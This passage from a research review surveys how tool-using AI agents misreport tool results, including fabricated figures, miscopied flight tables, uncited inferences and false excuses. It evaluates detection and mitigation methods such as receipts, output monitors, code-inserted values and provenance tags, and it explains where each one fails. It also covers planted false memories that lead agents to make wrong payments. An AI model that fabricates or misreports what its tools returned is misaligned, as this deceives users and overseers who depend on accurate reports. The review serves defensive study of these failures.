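| Changing a count | 87.6% |
| Presenting an inference as tool output | 82.3% |
| Citing a web page the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

Basu reports that the check detected 91% of errors overall and raised false alarms on 4% of the answers without errors. The six types of error were equally common, so the rates in the table should average 91%, but they average about 87%. The check took about 12 milliseconds per answer and needed no extra model call. Asking the model the same question twice and comparing the answers took three to five seconds and detected only 45% of errors.

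A 4% false alarm rate can still be a nuisance. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 answers contain a misreport. The system would flag about 46 of them along with 38 accurate answers, so nearly half of its warnings would be wrong.

The test also favored the system. Basu made the errors by editing correct answers, for example changing three emails to five, and several of these edits correspond directly to a field in the receipt. Real misreports may not match a field so directly. Models also have to supply the tags, which Claude did about 92% of the time and open models about 85%. The program treats an answer without tags as having no evidence, although it can still catch some wrong counts and missing calls in such an answer.

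Receipts would catch several of the misreports in the balance query. If the lookup returns `#Zx!!` and the agent answers $4,182.30, the receipt won't contain that figure. If the agent claims a lookup that never ran, there will be no receipt. But an agent that relays `#Zx!!` as the balance could pass, because the tool did return that value. A false excuse could also pass, though the program could detect that the answer doesn't mention an existing receipt.

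A signature is useful when someone could change the log later, such as a coding agent with access to the folder that holds it. An agent that can only write text and call a balance lookup cannot alter the harness's log, so an unsigned log would catch the same errors. In Basu's published format, the signature covers the fingerprints of the input and output but not the result count or the extracted facts, which are the fields the program compares with the answer. To verify those fields, someone would have to extract them again from the original output. This kind of protection seems rare, since Wang and colleagues found no reports of it in descriptions of the logging and provenance systems they reviewed.

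### A four-stage check

The researchers behind *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* built a monitor that reviews an agent's final answer before the user sees it. An early version asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones. The model couldn't verify what it was judging, so the researchers moved most of the work to code:

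1. Grounding: code extracts the main values from the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool output.
2. Restating: if the answer contains no value to check, the agent has to state its result again.
3. Recomputing: for sums, averages and counts, code repeats the calculation on the rows the agent retrieved and rejects a different result. This happens before the grounding stage rejects anything, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
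4. Drift: a language model checks only whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

The agent gets an explanation with each rejection and may revise its answer once, so the user can still get a correct answer after a mistaken rejection. The table shows the results on runs with a tool fault.

| | No monitor | Monitor without the drift check | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
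| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabrication | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

Some of this improvement may not have come from the four checks, because the monitor also included Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, which could give advice after a tool error. The share of correct answers rose most for the two Llama agents, by about 20 percentage points each. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its share of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points.

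The grounding rule is lenient. An answer that combines the real balance with an invented overdraft limit would pass, because one of its values appears in the log. But a strict rule can be worse than useless. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld any answer containing a number that appeared in no tool output. It withheld 62 answers from GPT-4o-mini for this reason, and only 24% of them were on tasks that the agent had got wrong without the monitor, compared with 56% of all tasks. Withholding answers at random would have caught more errors. One problem was that the rule treated list numbering and parts of dates as claims. (These percentages rely on crude word matching to decide which answers were wrong, so they are rough.)

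A strict rule could be more practical if the agent cited a tool call for each claim, because the citations would mark which numbers are claims and which call's output to check each one against.

### Letting code insert the values

The harness can prevent the model from miscopying values by inserting them directly from the tool log. Instead of writing $1,950.75, the bank's agent could write a placeholder such as `{call_1.balance}`, which the harness would replace with the logged figure. If the harness also required that field to contain a number, `#Zx!!` would produce an error message instead of a balance.

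Hoang, in *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, measured how often a commercial AI travel agent made errors when presenting flight results, using 50 searches in each of four conditions. In three conditions, the model copied the list of flights into a Markdown table, a block of JSON (a common format for structured data) or a format that the software enforced. All three had errors in 11% to 13% of cells, such as wrong times, shortened names and missing rows, and nothing warned the user. In the fourth condition, the harness sent the flights to the user's screen separately from the model's text. The data was always intact, because the model never rewrote it, and it arrived 3.8 times faster than the Markdown table.

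The scoring counts every cell as wrong if a table has the wrong number of rows, so the model may have changed fewer than 11% of the values. The trials also tested only the copying step, with the flight list already in the model's context.

In *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, Hoang (2026) then tested longer conversations, in which users narrowed their search with requests such as "only afternoon departures". In one version of the agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the flights in its context, filtered them itself and wrote out the new table. In the other, it only translated the request into filter settings, and code filtered the stored flights and sent them to the user. Both versions used the same saved search results. The code-based version was fully correct in 92.3% of 339 turns, and the version that rewrote the table in 45.7%.

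The difference grew with the size of the table. When Hoang varied only the number of flights, the model's accuracy fell from 83% with 5 flights to 6% with 100. The code-based version was correct in all 93 of its runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the first model, but got only half of the answers right with 198 flights. These are older models, and newer ones may handle longer tables.

Almost all errors in the size tests involved real flights. In one conversation, the model listed only 55 of 74 flights. When the user asked for afternoon departures, it filtered its own shortened list and gave 45 flights, although the correct number was 11. Mistakes like this can carry over to later turns because the model treats its own incomplete table as the search result.

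Hoang also looked for tables that the model had made up entirely. Across 1,306 turns, the model never made up a table when it had received the one the user was asking about. Every invented table came after the search results had failed to reach the model. This supports the interface explanation for fabrication and suggests that miscopying is a separate problem that occurs even when the result is present.

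The code-based version still failed in 26 turns. In 22 of them, the model had chosen the wrong filter settings, so the user saw real flights that didn't fit the request. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of copying, because Hoang changed how the agent stored, filtered and delivered the flights all at once. Hoang works for AwardWise, the company that runs the travel agent and already uses the code-based version.

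### What a matching log can't show

A false answer can match the log. If a sales table arrives with half its rows missing, an agent that adds it up gets the wrong total, and code that repeats the sum gets the same one. The four-stage monitor therefore helped little with partial data, where fabrication fell from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the drift check, the fabrication rate was 40.7%, slightly higher than with no monitor. In 224 of 324 runs with this fault, the monitor never acted, because it starts supervising only after an error appears.

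A receipt wouldn't help either, because it would record how many rows the tool returned, not how many the table contains. To find the error, the harness would need separate evidence, such as a row count from the database.

Similarly, if a search finds nobody only because the service doesn't recognise the job title, the receipt still records zero results, so the program would accept the false claim that no such people exist.

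A report can also match the log but answer the wrong question. If the user wanted the weather in London and the agent asked for Manchester, its report will agree with the tool's output. Gurram suggests comparing the arguments of each call with the user's request. For research, his own validator goes further by deriving the correct call from the question and recomputing its result. This requires tools that give the same answer every time, which rules out many live services.

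Even a report with the right call and the right number can mislead. If the test log shows 237 passes and three failures, and the agent writes "237 tests passed" and cites the log, the number is correct and the signature is valid, but the user may well conclude that nothing failed. Basu acknowledges that receipts can miss a subtly misleading paraphrase and don't test whether the agent's reasoning is sound.

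### Do tags help without a checker?

There are few controlled tests of tags alone, and the closest ones concern stored memories and web pages rather than misreported tool results.

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested six models in a simulated office job lasting 60 sessions. Some of the documents they read contained planted information. For example, a false bank account for a supplier could enter the agent's memory and later cause a wrong payment. In one condition, memories had no source labels. In another, each memory was labeled as coming from the user or from an outside document. In the third, the harness also enforced the labels, for example by asking the user to confirm before the agent acted on outside information. The table shows how often a planted item led to a wrong action.

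| Model | No labels | Labels only | Enforced labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labels alone nearly eliminated the problem in four models, although Haiku rarely had the problem without them. All six models could read the labels. When a model had both a trusted and an untrusted memory available and used one of them, it chose the trusted one in all 990 cases. The failures came when models were asked to act with only untrusted information, which Llama used in 347 of 349 cases and Terra in 145 of 214.

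An agent with an unusable payload is in a similar position. Even if its guess of $4,000 is labeled as a guess, the agent has no real balance to use instead. Going by Motwani's results, some models would decline to use the guess and others would report it anyway.

When there were no planted items, labels also reduced the share of requests that Gemini completed correctly without involving the user from 100% to 70%. This was partly because the harness merged related memories and gave each merged memory the lowest trust level among them, so models began to distrust things the user had told them. Context compaction could make tags inaccurate in the same way if a summary combines a tool result with a guess.

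Earlier tests of labels gave mixed results. Motwani reports that Zhan and colleagues found that labels reduced unauthorised actions from about half of cases to a few percent across seven models. A smaller study by Kwon found that an "unverified" tag gave little or unreliable protection.

How explicit the tag is also matters. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave models several web pages that repeated an invented claim from one weak source. When also given a map of which page cited which, the worst-performing model still presented the claim as established in 22 of 30 cases. It never did so when told outright that the claim had a weak origin.

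In another test, GPT-4o judged the sources correctly in 97 of 100 cases and wrote a summary for the next step. The model handling that step saw only the summary, and it called the claim established in 76 cases. When Jiao and colleagues attached GPT-4o's verdict to the summary, that number fell to three. The same approach might help with compaction. If the coding agent's summary had kept a tag marking "unrelated failures" as a guess, the next summary might still have included the failures.

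A provenance tag can discourage a model from using a bad value without supplying the correct one. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) reports that controlling memories by their source sharply reduced the reuse of outdated answers, but accuracy recovered only when the agent also received verified information.

Researchers have also trained models to write the tags themselves. In *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a model that answers questions about images cites a tool call for every sentence, such as OCR_1 for the first use of a text reader. It also identifies the supporting evidence and whether the sentence quotes it, summarizes it or infers something from it. During reinforcement learning, an answer receives a reward only if it is correct and every citation passes the checks.

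Training on examples with citations gave 73.6% accuracy, compared with 70.9% for the same model trained only to use tools. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 78.2%, and the score for traceable answers rose from 77.5% to 93.6%. The first comparison is the better guide to what citing adds, which is a small gain of 2.7 percentage points.

Good citations don't guarantee good answers, though. *GenProve* (2026) describes a similar method for text. Removing its reward for resembling the reference answer left citation scores high but made the answers worse. Yu and colleagues also point out that a valid citation doesn't prove the model used the evidence it cites. A model could write a figure from memory and then cite a tool call whose output happens to contain it.
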